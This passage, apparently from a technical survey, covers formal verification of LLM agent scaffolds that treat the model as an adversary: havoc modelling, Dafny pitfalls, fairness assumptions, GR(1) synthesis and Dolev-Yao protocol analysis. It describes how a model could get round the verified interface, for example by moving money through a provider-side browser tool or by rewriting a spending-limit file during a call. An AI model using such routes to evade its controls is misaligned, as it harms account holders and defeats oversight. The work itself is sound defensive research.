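        calls = calls + 1
        ...                            # parse, check and pay as before
    except ServiceError:
        continue
```

The agent must send at most 5 requests. If every model call returns text, `calls` counts the requests and the limit is easy to prove. But if the service responds to every request with an error, the line that increments `calls` never runs and the agent sends requests forever. The verifier would have found this run if the declared return type had included a value for errors. Incrementing `calls` before each request fixes this.

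A reply may also contain more than the scaffold expects. Here the declared type is a list of exactly one positive amount:

```
payments = parse(call_model(build_input(history)))
if spent + payments[0] <= 100:
    for p in payments: execute_payment(p)
    spent = spent + payments[0]
```

A reply containing two payments of 60 passes the check, and the program sends 120. An empty reply crashes the program at `payments[0]`. Refusals and timeouts also need their own values, unless the parser turns them into Other. A truncated reply can't break the budget limit if the parser can still classify it, because the proof covers any amount in the remaining text.

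Dafny's reference manual describes an external method, `Random`, that takes a number `n` and should return a natural number below `n`. Its code lies outside Dafny, so nobody has proved that it does. The manual suggests a wrapper that tests the result with `expect`, a statement that the verifier assumes is true and the compiled program checks, halting if it is false. The manual notes that nothing checks that the result is non-negative, which the verifier assumes from the return type `nat`. It would be better to declare the result as an integer and test both bounds.

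For a model call, this means declaring the rawest value the service can return and letting verified code narrow it down. A branch that treats bad values as Other is usually better than `expect`, because a model that can make an `expect` fail can halt the agent at any time. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) places a function between the model and the tools that maps every possible output either to a declared capability, such as reading a file, or to a refusal, so no output falls outside the type. The function also makes the choices finite. With 10 capabilities and 8 tool calls, there are $11^8$, or about 214 million, sequences of capabilities and refusals, which Metere considers few enough to enumerate.

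The scaffold also needs a defined reaction to every value. Moon and Varshney's soundness theorem requires at least one possible step for every combination of state and action, and they represent a rejected action as an event with no effect. Their proof covers only what happens after parsing and assumes that the parser delivers values of the right type.

### The rest of the state

The next program makes one call and keeps its spending limit in a settings file:

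```
settings.limit = 100
answer = parse(call_model(build_input(history)))
if answer is Pay(amount) and spent + amount <= settings.limit:
    execute_payment(amount)
    spent = spent + amount
```

If the call changes only `answer`, the limit is still 100 at the check, and the verifier accepts the claim that `spent` never exceeds 100. But if the model service offers a tool that runs code and can write to the folder with the settings file, the limit could change to 1,000 during the call, and the scaffold would then execute Pay(500).

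In Dafny, a `modifies` clause lists the objects that a method may change. If `settings` is in the clause, the proof fails, and the designer can fix the program by copying the limit into a local variable that the service cannot reach. If the clause is missing, Dafny assumes that the call leaves `settings` unchanged. As in Boogie, Dafny does not check this assumption when the method has no body, and the manual lists a forgotten `modifies` clause as a common mistake.

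*Modeling External State Correctly* (2023), a page of the Dafny project's wiki, describes a key-value table written in C# and declared in Dafny. The declaration of the method `Put` has a postcondition that the table now contains the new key, but it has no `modifies` clause, so Dafny also infers that the table hasn't changed. These contradict each other, so Dafny can prove any assertion, even `assert false`. The page recommends writing a dummy implementation in Dafny. If one satisfies the declaration, the declaration can't be contradictory, though it may still be wrong about the C# code.

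This check doesn't help much with a model call. A declaration with no postcondition and no `modifies` clause contradicts nothing, and a dummy model that always returns Finish satisfies it. Finding the error requires knowing what the service does.

Some services might also retain information from earlier conversations. The budget proof still holds because it covers every possible answer, but the secrecy check with two copies of the scaffold relies on equal inputs getting equal answers. If an earlier session left the secret in the service's memory, the answers can depend on the secret even when the inputs are equal, and the check would accept a scaffold that leaks.

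### Effects that bypass the interface

*Effect exclusivity* is the condition that every external effect the model can cause passes through the interface that the proof models. This program violates it:

```
answer = parse(call_model(build_input(history), service_tools = [browser]))
if answer is Pay(amount) and amount >= 0 and spent + amount <= 100:
    execute_payment(amount)
    sent, spent = sent + amount, spent + amount
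```

The proof that `sent` stays at or below 100 is correct, but it does not limit how much money leaves the account. The service gives the model a browser, and if the browser holds a login for the bank, the model can transfer 500 before the call returns. The transfer changes no variable in the scaffold, so `sent` is still 0.

Moon and Varshney treat these two claims separately. They prove that every event in the model of the framework obeys the policy. A corollary extends this to the real world, assuming that every externally visible effect corresponds to a modelled event. They list direct Python calls and open access to files or the network among the things that would violate this assumption, and recommend a sandbox around the verified framework. But a sandbox on the scaffold's machine would not have stopped the browser, because the browser runs on the provider's machines. The designer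 has to switch such a tool off, keep credentials away from it, or include its effects in the proof.

Metere relies on a similar assumption, that the runtime can intercept every tool call before it reaches the host's interfaces. According to Metere, every harness that adopts SKILL.md, a file convention for describing agent add-ons, satisfies this assumption. That doesn't seem to follow, because the convention doesn't determine whether a model service runs tools of its own.

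The condition can also hold but guarantee very little. If the interface includes a tool that runs any shell command, every effect may pass through the interface, but the proof can show only that the agent ran some command. Moon and Varshney make this point and recommend keeping the interface narrow.

### Calls that never return

Havoc always finishes. A network request may not:

```
lock(account)
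answer = parse(call_model(build_input(history)))
unlock(account)
```

A verifier that assumes the model call returns will prove that the program ends with the account unlocked. But if the service never responds, the account stays locked. The budget is safe either way, because a run stuck in a call makes no further payments through the scaffold. Any requirement that the program finish or clean up fails, and so does the earlier result that the payment agent always stops.

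Dafny proves termination only for loops and recursive calls. An external method has no body that could contain either, so a caller can assume it returns. To remove that assumption, the programmer adds `decreases *` to the declaration. Dafny then skips the termination proof and requires the same annotation on every method that calls this one, which for a model call probably means most of the scaffold. The declaration that Moon and Varshney print lacks this annotation. This doesn't affect the safety properties they prove, but their result doesn't prove that the framework terminates.

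The timer and default answer described earlier preserve the termination guarantee, provided the timer works. The scaffold must also ignore late replies, or it may treat one as the answer to its next request.

### Equal inputs, different answers

Verification languages offer another way to represent unknown code, an *uninterpreted function*. The verifier knows nothing about such a function except that equal inputs give equal outputs. It looks as noncommittal as havoc, but it permits fewer runs:

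```
if spent + amount(call_model(x)) <= 100:
    execute_payment(amount(call_model(x)))
```

If `call_model` is treated as a mathematical function, both calls return the same amount and the budget proof succeeds, assuming amounts are positive. But a real model may return 60 the first time and 600 the second. Few people would write these two lines, but a scaffold has the same problem if it crashes after the check and then calls the model again instead of reading a stored answer.

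In Dafny, the result of a `method` can differ from call to call, while a `function` is a mathematical function of its inputs and of any state that its `reads` clause names. The manual lists forgetting the `reads` clause as another common mistake with external code. The third version of the wiki's table example makes this mistake when it declares the table's contents as a function. The table's address is the same before and after `Put`, so Dafny infers that the contents are the same too, and `assert false` succeeds again.

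In practice, a model can give different outputs for the same input even with its randomness switched off, so it isn't a function. With randomness off, the model picks the highest-scoring token at each step, but the scores can vary slightly between runs because computers round after each arithmetic operation and parallel hardware doesn't always add numbers in the same order. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of such small differences in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Most tiny changes to the numerical representation of an input had no effect on the model's final internal state, but a few caused a sudden jump.

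They also tested near-ties by moving the representation for the prompt "The capital of France is" to a point where the two leading tokens had almost equal scores. They then varied it around that point by at most $10^{-8}$ in each of two directions, in steps of $10^{-10}$. Depending on the directions, 15.4 to 16.3% of neighbouring points had different top-scoring tokens. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ as well.

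Islam and colleagues made these changes deliberately and chose a near-tie, so the percentages don't measure how often a service answers the same request differently. They cite earlier work on variation between runs with identical inputs, including a report that MetaGPT, a multi-agent framework, produced non-reproducible outputs on 31% of the planning tasks it was given. They hypothesize that rounding explains a significant share of such failures. A soundness argument doesn't need the rate, because one differing answer invalidates a proof that assumes identical requests get identical answers.

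The same evidence weakens a test from the discussion of spurious counterexamples. If a model is given the exact history once, with randomness off, and doesn't return Pay(500), that result doesn't quite rule out the run in which it does.

A function is a sound model of the call if its argument is the complete sequence of inputs so far, because, as with strategies, that argument never repeats within a run. The current input alone isn't enough, because a scaffold that shortens its history may send the same text again, and the function would then have to return the same output.

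### While the scaffold waits

Havoc is a single step, while a real call may take seconds or minutes, and other programs keep running. Suppose two copies of this agent share one budget:

```
remaining = 100 - spent
answer = parse(call_model(build_input(remaining, history)))
if answer is Pay(amount) and amount <= remaining:
    execute_payment(amount)
    spent = spent + amount
```

The proof is correct when only one copy of the agent runs. If two copies share a budget, both can read that 100 remains, wait for their models, receive Pay(60) and pay, sending 120 in total. The model calls don't change the budget, but one agent's payment reduces it after the other has read it and before the other pays.

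After the model call, the scaffold should read `spent` again and hold a lock from that read until it has paid and updated the total. The proof then havocs both `spent` and the answer at the model call, and assumes that `spent` is still at most 100. This assumption is a rely condition in Jones's sense, and it is justified if every other program that can change `spent` provably keeps it within the limit.

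A verifier for sequential programs doesn't require any of this. Dafny, a sequential language, lets a programmer mark a method as safe to run concurrently only if the method neither reads nor writes shared mutable state. Moon and Varshney exclude concurrency from their theorem.

### Assumptions after the call

An `assume` after the call removes answers from $\mathrm{Abs}(s)$, whether or not the model can give them. Suppose payments have a currency and the budget is 100 euros:

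```
havoc amount, currency
assume currency == EUR
if amount >= 0 and spent + amount <= 100:
    execute_payment(amount, currency)
    spent = spent + amount
```

The verifier accepts the claim that at most 100 euros leave the account. But the compiled program does not check the currency, so it will also send 100 pounds, which is worth more than 100 euros. Turning the `assume` into a condition of the `if` takes one line and removes the problem.

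Dafny warns about every `assume` unless it is annotated with `{:axiom}`. `expect` is safer because the program checks the condition when it runs. However, the verifier assumes the condition holds after the `expect`, so a later `assert` of the same condition always succeeds.

Assumptions can also appear far from the call. Verus is a verifier for Rust programs, and its *Assumptions and trusted components* lists the ways assumptions enter a proof. Besides `assume` statements, these include axioms and the specifications of functions whose bodies Verus does not check. A model call is normally such a function, and Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* warns that a wrong specification can undermine Verus' guarantees. Dafny has an option to check the written pre- and postconditions of external methods at run time, which at least exposes a false one when a real answer violates it.

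### An adversary that is too strong

All the errors so far make $\mathrm{Abs}(s)$ too small. Making it too large is sound, but proofs of requirements that the real system meets may then fail. In this program, a secret code lifts the spending limit:

```
key  = random string of 128 bits        # never part of the model's input
text = call_model(build_input(history))
if text == key: unlimited = true
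assert not unlimited
```

The verifier rejects the assertion because one of the strings that havoc allows is the key. A real model with no information about the key would have to guess it.

The difference lies in the order of the choices. Havoc picks the text after the program has picked the key, so a matching text always exists. Fix the model's strategy first and then draw the key at random. As long as every guess is wrong, the model sees the same responses whatever the key is, so its first $n$ guesses are the same for all the keys it has not yet hit. At most $n$ keys can therefore lose, and

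$$\text{for every } \sigma:\quad \Pr_{key}\big[\sigma \text{ guesses the key within } n \text{ calls}\big] \le \frac{n}{2^{128}}.$$

For five calls this is about $1.5 \times 10^{-38}$. A verifier that doesn't support probabilities can't express this bound. The designer can write `assume text != key` and justify it with this calculation, but the calculation no longer applies if the key reaches the model's input, for instance through a log file. Protocol analysts have a general way of restricting an attacker to messages it could construct. For a scaffold it is simpler, where possible, to accept the code only over a channel that never carries the model's text. The verifier can then prove the assertion without accounting for guesses.

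Havocking too many variables can also make a proof fail. If the abstract call may change every variable of the scaffold, it may set `spent` to 500, and no budget proof can succeed. A designer who is unsure what a call can change should still begin with the larger set, because leaving out a variable that the call can change produces no warning. With the larger set, a failed proof shows which variable matters, and the designer can then look for a mechanism that protects it.

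### A checklist

Someone who verifies a scaffold could go through its model calls as follows.

1. List everything the client library can deliver for one request, including errors, timeouts, refusals, empty or cut-off text, and several tool calls in one reply. Give each a value in the declared type and a defined reaction in the scaffold.
2. Apply havoc to the raw reply, so that the parser is part of the proof. If the proof has to start after the parser, add the parser to the list of trusted code.
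3. Find every object, file and database record that the call can alter, including objects that the scaffold hands to the client library. Declare them as modifiable, or copy the values that matter to a place the service can't reach.
4. Find out which tools the provider runs itself. Switch them off or model their effects. For secrecy claims, also find out what the service remembers between sessions.
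5. Put a timer around the call, or declare that it may never return and drop all claims about finishing. Block the network connection during a test run and see what the scaffold does.
6. Declare the call as a method or a havoc. Use a function only if its argument is the complete sequence of inputs.
7. Look for values that the scaffold reads before the call and relies on afterwards. If another program can change them, read them again and hold a lock until the action is complete.
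8. Search the proof for `assume`, for axioms, for postconditions on external code, and for annotations that switch verification off, such as Dafny's `{:verify false}`. Replace each with a run-time check, or write down why it is true of any model.
9. When a proof fails only because the abstract model guesses a secret or alters something out of its reach, narrow the havoc by exactly that much, and record the mechanism or calculation that justifies it.

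## Task completion under an adversarial model, and fairness assumptions

A scaffold that leaves the payment decision to the model cannot guarantee that the agent pays the invoice. As the earlier examples showed, the model may answer Other every time or Finish at once. Rephrasing the request, adding examples or repeating the question changes only the model's input, and the model may respond the same way whatever the input.

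### Three levels of completion

"The agent finishes" can mean any of three things:

1. The loop stops.
2. The loop stops, and the scaffold reports either a result or a failure.
3. The task is done.

The payment agent already stops with every model, because `5 - calls` falls on each pass. But it reports nothing, so a user can't tell a run that paid the invoice from one in which the model answered Finish at once. A fallback after the loop fixes this:

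```
if paid: outcome = "paid"
else:    outcome = "not paid, passed to a person"
```

Every run that leaves the loop sets `outcome`, so the user always gets a report. The report is also true, because the scaffold derives it from `paid`, which only the scaffold can set. If the scaffold forwarded the model's claim to have paid, the user would still get a report, but it could be false. As before, the proof needs a timer around the model call. If the fallback calls another model, that call needs its own time limit.

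Whether the task gets done depends on the model, so proving that it will get done requires an assumption about the model. Published requirements often mix properties that need such an assumption with properties that don't. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes a host agent that splits a user's request into sub-tasks and hands them to other agents and tools. The paper lists 30 properties in temporal logic but doesn't verify an implementation. One property requires every sub-task to end as completed, failed for good or cancelled. This only requires the scaffold to report an outcome, so a scaffold that limits retries can meet it with any model. Without a limit, the paper's rules allow a sub-task to fail and be retried forever, which can also happen with real agents.

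Two other properties, labeled "fairness", require every call to another agent or a tool server to eventually receive a response, and a timeout counts as one. A timer can therefore enforce both without any assumption about the model. But it can't enforce the property that the model eventually produces a plan once the user's intent is clear, because an arbitrary model may produce nonsense instead.

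Properties can also require an assumption in combination, which is easy to miss when reading them separately. One of the 30 properties requires the host agent to eventually start every sub-task in a plan. Another forbids starting a sub-task before the ones it depends on have completed. Together they require every sub-task that another depends on to *succeed*, so a model that can make such a sub-task fail permanently can prevent the agent from satisfying both.

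### Weak and strong fairness

A fairness assumption is the usual way to rule out a model that refuses forever. In linear temporal logic, $\mathsf{G}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every step from now on, and $\mathsf{F}\,p$ means that it holds now or at some later step. So $\mathsf{GF}\,p$ means that $p$ holds infinitely often, and $\mathsf{FG}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every step from some point on. Let *ask* be true at each step where the scaffold calls the model, and *ok* at each step where it gets a valid answer. Then

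$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{weak fairness:}\quad & \mathsf{FG}\,\textit{ask} \Rightarrow \mathsf{GF}\,\textit{ok}\\
\text{strong fairness:}\quad & \mathsf{GF}\,\textit{ask} \Rightarrow \mathsf{GF}\,\textit{ok}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Weak fairness guarantees valid answers only if the scaffold eventually does nothing except ask, while strong fairness requires only that it ask infinitely often, whatever it does in between. Most scaffolds take other steps between calls, such as logging a failure. A single such step after each call makes *ask* false infinitely often, so weak fairness holds even if every answer is invalid.

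### Asking again until the answer is valid

Many scaffolds contain a loop like this one:

```
repeat:
    answer  = parse(call_model(build_input(history)))
    history = history + [answer]
until valid(answer)
```

Under demonic choice, a loop that asks the model until it returns a valid answer can run forever, because the model may return an invalid answer every time. Under strong fairness, the loop ends. If the scaffold kept asking forever, the model would eventually have to return a valid answer, which would end the loop.

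Fairness doesn't limit the number of tries, because for any $n$, a model that gives $n$ invalid answers and only valid ones afterwards is fair. So no scaffold that relies on the model can both stop with every model and complete the task with every fair one. Suppose the scaffold gives up on the always-Other model after $n$ calls. It would also give up on a fair model that answers Other $n$ times and would answer Pay(60) on the next call.

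To get a bound, assume that each try succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon$, whatever came before. Each try then fails with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$ given all the earlier failures, and multiplying these gives

$$\Pr(\text{the first } n \text{ tries all fail}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the chance of ten failures in a row is at most $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.107, and the expected number of tries is at most 5. A limit of five calls leaves a failure probability of up to 0.33, and a limit of 21 calls brings it below 1%. Unlike fairness, this assumption is compatible with a call limit. The loop stops with every model, and it succeeds with a known probability if the assumption is true.

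The words "whatever came before" are essential. Suppose a model always reads one invoice in five correctly and always fails on the other four. A test with one try per invoice measures a success rate of 0.2, but ten tries on a random invoice all fail with probability 0.8. An attacker who writes the invoice may be able to reduce the success rate to zero, and no earlier measurement rules that out.

Even a fair model may leave the payment agent's invoice unpaid. Let *ok* mean that the model returns Pay(60), and suppose there is no call limit. If the model returns Finish first, the scaffold stops calling it, and strong fairness holds trivially. If the model returns Pay(50) first and Pay(60) on every later call, it also satisfies strong fairness, but the scaffold has already spent too much to pay the invoice and rejects every later request. So, in addition to the fairness assumption, the scaffold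 must ignore Finish until it has paid the invoice and reject any other payment that would leave less than 60. With these changes, it keeps calling the model until the invoice is paid and always has enough money to pay it, so the first Pay(60) succeeds.

### When no state recurs

Fairness is often defined for individual states: if a run visits a state infinitely often, it also takes each option available there infinitely often. This works well on a small, finite graph. But the retry loop adds every failed answer to its history, so it never visits the same state twice, and the assumption holds trivially for a run in which all answers are invalid.

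Sending exactly the same input on every retry would make states recur. But a model with its randomness switched off will usually repeat the same invalid answer, so the fairness assumption is false for that model.

The definitions with *ask* and *ok* avoid this problem because they treat all states in which the scaffold asks as one group. Amir Pnueli generalised the idea in 1983 with *extreme fairness*, which he developed for programs that make random choices. Extreme fairness applies to every condition on states that a fixed logical language can express. If the program makes a random choice infinitely often in states that meet the condition, each outcome of that choice must occur infinitely often in such states. "The scaffold is waiting for an answer and has not paid the invoice" is a suitable condition, however long the history has become.

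The language has to be fixed because the definition would otherwise be too strict. Someone could take a run and choose the condition "this is one of the states in which the model failed". If no state recurs, the model never succeeds in any of those states, so every run with infinitely many failures would count as unfair.

Extreme fairness suits coin tosses, where an outcome with a fixed positive probability recurs with probability one. A language model's chance of success may shrink as its input fills up with failed attempts. Suppose try $k$ succeeds with probability $1/(k+1)^2$, so the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The probability that every try fails is

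$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right)=\frac12.$$

Success is possible on every try, yet half of all runs never succeed. Starting each retry from a fresh conversation removes this reason for decline but doesn't prove that a constant $\varepsilon$ exists.

### Why no monitor can refute fairness

Fairness is a liveness property, so no log can show that a model has broken it. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) points out that a monitor can't confirm such a property either, because a model that has given a thousand valid answers may never give another.

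Assuming that a valid answer comes within ten tries is stronger than assuming that one comes eventually, but a monitor can detect a violation and trigger the fallback. Distributed systems often use a compromise called partial synchrony, in which a time limit on message delivery holds only after some unknown point.

### GR(1): fairness in, fairness out

GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, is the restricted form of LTL that avoids the doubly exponential cost of full synthesis. Its central part is

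$$(\mathsf{GF}\,A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{GF}\,A_m)\ \Rightarrow\ (\mathsf{GF}\,G_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{GF}\,G_n).$$

If each condition $A_i$ on the environment recurs forever, the system must make each of its goals $G_j$ recur forever. Full specifications also include starting conditions and rules for single steps. Krishna and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must keep visiting every room if every door keeps opening. A one-off task also fits this form if a flag such as `paid` stays true once the scaffold sets it.

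GR(1) synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of game states, but $v$ true-or-false variables can produce $2^v$ states. This is why *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) calls synthesis polynomial, while *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) calls it singly exponential.

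Practical tools avoid listing these states one by one, so the running time is hard to predict. Conner and colleagues synthesised a controller for a simulated delivery robot from a specification with 37 true-or-false variables in 335 seconds. Adding storage doors raised the number of variables to 53, which multiplied the possible combinations by 65,536 but the time by only 11. With the doors included, changing only the order in which the variables were declared made the slowest run 99 times as long as the fastest.

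Weak fairness fits the GR(1) form because $\mathsf{FG}\,\textit{ask} \Rightarrow \mathsf{GF}\,\textit{ok}$ is equivalent to $\mathsf{GF}(\neg\textit{ask} \vee \textit{ok})$. Both formulas mean that the scaffold is infinitely often not asking, or infinitely often gets a valid answer. Strong fairness doesn't fit because no single recurring condition expresses it. This difference causes both of the following traps.

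### Two ways to prove nothing

The robots that Conner and colleagues study are controlled in much the same way as an agent. A supervisor picks an action, such as moving or grasping, and the environment decides whether it succeeds. An environment that always reports failure makes the goal unrealizable, just as a model that always answers Other does. A natural remedy is to assume, for each action that can fail,

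$$\mathsf{GF}(\textit{ask} \Rightarrow \textit{ok}),$$

which is weak fairness. (In their version, the success report comes one step after the action.)

This assumption was too weak for the delivery robot, whose supervisor has to log each failure before retrying. No move is being attempted during logging, so the assumption holds even if every move fails. The synthesis tool found no winning strategy under any of 22 variable orderings, with either of two action encodings. The same happened in a river-crossing puzzle with compulsory logging. The assumption was sufficient in a coffee machine example, where the supervisor can retry immediately.

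To bridge the logging step, Conner and colleagues tested a variable, here called *pending*, that becomes true when the supervisor attempts an action and stays true until the action succeeds. The assumption becomes $\mathsf{GF}(\textit{pending} \Rightarrow \textit{ok})$. With this change, the tool found a winning strategy for the delivery robot, but the strategy could win by abandoning the task after a failed move. If the supervisor never tries to move again, *pending* stays true forever, because only an attempted action can succeed. The assumption is then false, so the supervisor no longer has to complete the task.

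In one of these strategies, the robot ends up trying to put an item down over and over, so it never moves again or completes the delivery. All 44 strategies for the basic delivery task (22 orderings, two encodings) contained such a trap. The resources used in synthesis didn't reveal the problem, since peak memory use was within 6% of that for a sound formulation. The coffee machine and the river crossing used the same kind of assumption, but their strategies contained no traps.

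Under the *pending* assumption, a payment scaffold could ask once, receive Other and stop, and the theorem "If the model is fair, the agent pays" would still be true of it. A useful assumption should be false when the model causes the failure and true when the scaffold does. The table compares the three assumptions on runs in which the model never gives a valid answer.

| What the scaffold does | $\mathsf{GF}(\textit{ask} \Rightarrow \textit{ok})$ | $\mathsf{GF}(\textit{pending} \Rightarrow \textit{ok})$ | $\mathsf{GF}\,\textit{ask} \Rightarrow \mathsf{GF}\,\textit{ok}$ |
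|---|---|---|---|
| Asks at every step | false | false | false |
| Asks, logs the failure, asks again, and so on | true | false | false |
| Asks once and gives up | true | false | true |

Only strong fairness has the right value in every row. However, it takes synthesis outside GR(1), and general algorithms need time exponential in the number of such assumptions. Ordinary model checking can handle strong fairness for an existing scaffold with a reasonable amount of computation, so a designer who only wants to verify one has little reason to use the other two assumptions.

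### Checks and repairs

Maoz and Ringert developed a test for specifications that a system could win by blocking its environment. The test replaces the system's goals with an impossible one and checks whether the system can still win. If it can, it must be making the assumptions about its environment false. A specification is called *well-separated* if the system cannot win this way.

Conner and colleagues ran this test on their specifications, and it flagged every one that led to a trap. It also flagged five delivery specifications whose strategies were fine, because of how a rule against carrying two items at once was worded. Rewording the rule cleared all five without changing the strategies. Conner and colleagues therefore treat the test's result as a warning and also audit the finished strategy. The audit searches the strategy's graph for cycles from which the goal is no longer reachable,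 and takes time proportional to the graph's size. The original payment agent would fail this audit, because after a payment of 50 no sequence of answers leads to a paid invoice.

A clean audit shows only that the goal remains reachable. The supervisor may still repeat a cycle forever without taking the exit.

Adding a duty to retry doesn't solve the problem if the duty is just another goal. Conner and colleagues tried this on the delivery robot and got the same trap, since a false assumption cancels the new goal along with the old one. Their preferred formulation makes no fairness assumption and weakens the goal instead:

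$$\mathsf{GF}(\textit{goal} \vee \textit{an attempt has just failed}).$$

The supervisor must reach its goal if only finitely many attempts fail, but it may never do so if failures continue forever, even if many attempts succeed in between. Of the formulations compared, only this one, without the *pending* variable, produced working controllers in all six comparisons with both encodings.

For a quadcopter, a reported failure counted as an acceptable end. The plain weak-fairness assumption also worked there, because the supervisor could abort the flight and didn't need the failed action to succeed eventually. Similarly, it is much easier to guarantee that the payment agent stops with a report than that it completes the payment.

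Georgescu and colleagues repair specifications while the system is running. In one example, a mine pump must run when water is high and stay off when methane is present, and the specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the program weakens the assumption to fit what happened, and weakens the goals only if no strategy can still meet them. It then builds a new shield, which keeps progress possible but does not force the agent to make any, like a payment scaffold that always keeps 60 in reserve. This method suits assumptions that fail at a definite step. A model that breaks a fairness assumption never triggers the repair, because there is no particular step at which the assumption fails.

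### Environments that are unknown but not hostile

Standard GR(1) strategies may abandon every goal as soon as one assumption fails. They also guard against implausibly hostile environments, such as one where doors close whenever a robot vacuum cleaner approaches. Krishna and colleagues propose an adaptive strategy for environments that aren't adversarial. They assume that the set of conditions the environment fulfils infinitely often doesn't depend on the system's strategy, as long as that strategy leaves the environment able to fulfil them all. They also assume that, for any fixed strategy, the gap between successive occurrences of each such condition is bounded, though the system need not know the bound.

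Before deployment, Krishna and colleagues' method computes a strategy for every subset of the assumptions, or $2^m$ strategies for $m$ assumptions. Each strategy achieves as many goals as possible when only that subset holds, and none blocks the environment. During the run, a monitor for each assumption estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely the assumed condition is to keep recurring. At every step the system draws a strategy at random, favouring those that fit the current estimates. Krishna and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the system eventually settles on the strategy for the subset that actually holds.

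A scaffold could use this to choose between several models, assuming for each one that it keeps giving valid answers if asked repeatedly. If two of three models never give a valid answer, the scaffold would gradually rely on the third. But the independence condition looks doubtful for language models, because how the scaffold phrases its requests can affect whether a model ever gives a valid answer. An attacker who adapts to the scaffold's behaviour violates the condition.

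Learning also takes time. The theoretical bound is exponential, although the prototype settled within a few hundred steps on all the benchmarks. If each step is a model call, an agent limited to five calls stops long before the estimates become useful.

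## The precedent of Dolev-Yao attackers in protocol verification

Cryptographers have been verifying protocols against an arbitrary adversary for more than forty years. A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages by which two parties on an open network agree on a key or prove who they are. An attacker who controls the network can send either party anything, much as an arbitrary model can return anything to the scaffold. But protocol analysts also restrict what the attacker can know, while plain havoc puts no such restriction on the model.

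The standard attacker in protocol verification comes from Dolev and Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). This attacker can read, block, alter and replay every message, and is also a legitimate user with whom others may start a conversation, but it cannot break the encryption. Paulson explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (2022) that no protocol could be secure otherwise, and that the aim of the analysis is to find attacks that bypass the encryption.

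Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a secret $M$. Write $\{M\}_B$ for $M$ encrypted with Bob's public key. Anyone can encrypt with this key, but only Bob can decrypt the result. Alice sends her name and $\{M\}_B$, and Bob confirms by returning $\{M\}_A$, which is $M$ encrypted with Alice's key. An attacker can intercept Alice's message and send $\{M\}_B$ to Bob under the attacker's own name. Bob follows the protocol and returns $M$ encrypted with the attacker's key, so the attacker can read it.

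Putting the sender's name inside the encryption prevents this. But also encrypting $M$ a second time, in an inner layer, makes the protocol insecure again. Honest users now decrypt an inner message that the attacker can supply, so the attacker can put an intercepted message inside a new one and get the original recipient to decrypt it.

Some of these attacks work only if an honest user happens to start a conversation later. Dolev and Yao still call a protocol insecure in this case because their definition, like demonic choice, is based on the worst case.

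### What the attacker can deduce

Let $K$ be the set of messages the attacker knows, and write $K \vdash m$ if the attacker can construct $m$ from them. Cortier and Kremer (2017), in *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols*, give the usual rules. An attacker who has everything above a line can obtain what is below it:

$$
\frac{x \quad y}{\langle x,y\rangle}
\qquad \frac{\langle x,y\rangle}{x}
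\qquad \frac{\langle x,y\rangle}{y}
$$

$$
\frac{x \quad y}{\mathrm{senc}(x,y)}
\qquad \frac{\mathrm{senc}(x,y) \quad y}{x}
\qquad \frac{x \quad y}{\mathrm{aenc}(x,y)}
\qquad \frac{\mathrm{aenc}(x,\mathrm{pk}(y)) \quad y}{x}
$$

Here $\langle x,y\rangle$ is a pair, $\mathrm{senc}(x,y)$ is $x$ encrypted with a shared key $y$, and $\mathrm{aenc}(x,\mathrm{pk}(y))$ is $x$ encrypted with the public key for the private key $y$. For example, suppose the attacker has seen $\langle k_1,k_2\rangle$, $\langle k_3,a\rangle$ and $\mathrm{senc}(n,\langle k_1,k_3\rangle)$. The attacker can split the two pairs to get $k_1$ and $k_3$, join these to form the key $\langle k_1,k_3\rangle$, and decrypt the last message to get $n$.

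In a verification language, receiving a message from this attacker would be

$$\text{havoc } m;\quad \text{assume } K \vdash m.$$

As with any `assume`, the proof covers a real attacker only if that attacker cannot do what the assumption excludes.

### A flaw that went unnoticed for 17 years

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published their public-key protocol in 1978. Leaving out the steps that fetch public keys, it has three messages:

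$$
\begin{aligned}
1.\quad & A \to B: \{N_a, A\}_B\\
2.\quad & B \to A: \{N_a, N_b\}_A\\
3.\quad & A \to B: \{N_b\}_B
\end{aligned}
$$

$N_a$ and $N_b$ are nonces, random numbers that Alice and Bob generate for this run only. Only Bob can decrypt message 1, so when $N_a$ comes back, Alice concludes that Bob is there. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice when $N_b$ comes back.

In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), Lowe analysed the protocol with FDR, a model checker that tests whether a specification allows every sequence of events a system can produce. He modelled Alice, Bob and the most general intruder he could define, one that can at any time intercept any message or send any message it can construct from what it knows. FDR confirmed that Alice completes a run with Bob only if Bob took part. It also found a sequence in which Bob completes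 a run with Alice although she never contacted him.

The attack starts when Alice opens an ordinary conversation with the intruder, here called Ivan. $I(A)$ stands for Ivan posing as Alice.

$$
\begin{aligned}
& A \to I: \{N_a, A\}_I && \text{Alice greets Ivan}\\
& I(A) \to B: \{N_a, A\}_B && \text{Ivan re-encrypts her greeting for Bob}\\
& B \to I(A): \{N_a, N_b\}_A && \text{Bob replies, and Ivan cannot read it}\\
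& I \to A: \{N_a, N_b\}_A && \text{Ivan passes the reply to Alice}\\
& A \to I: \{N_b\}_I && \text{Alice opens it and returns } N_b \text{ to Ivan}\\
& I(A) \to B: \{N_b\}_B && \text{Ivan completes the run with Bob}
\end{aligned}
$$

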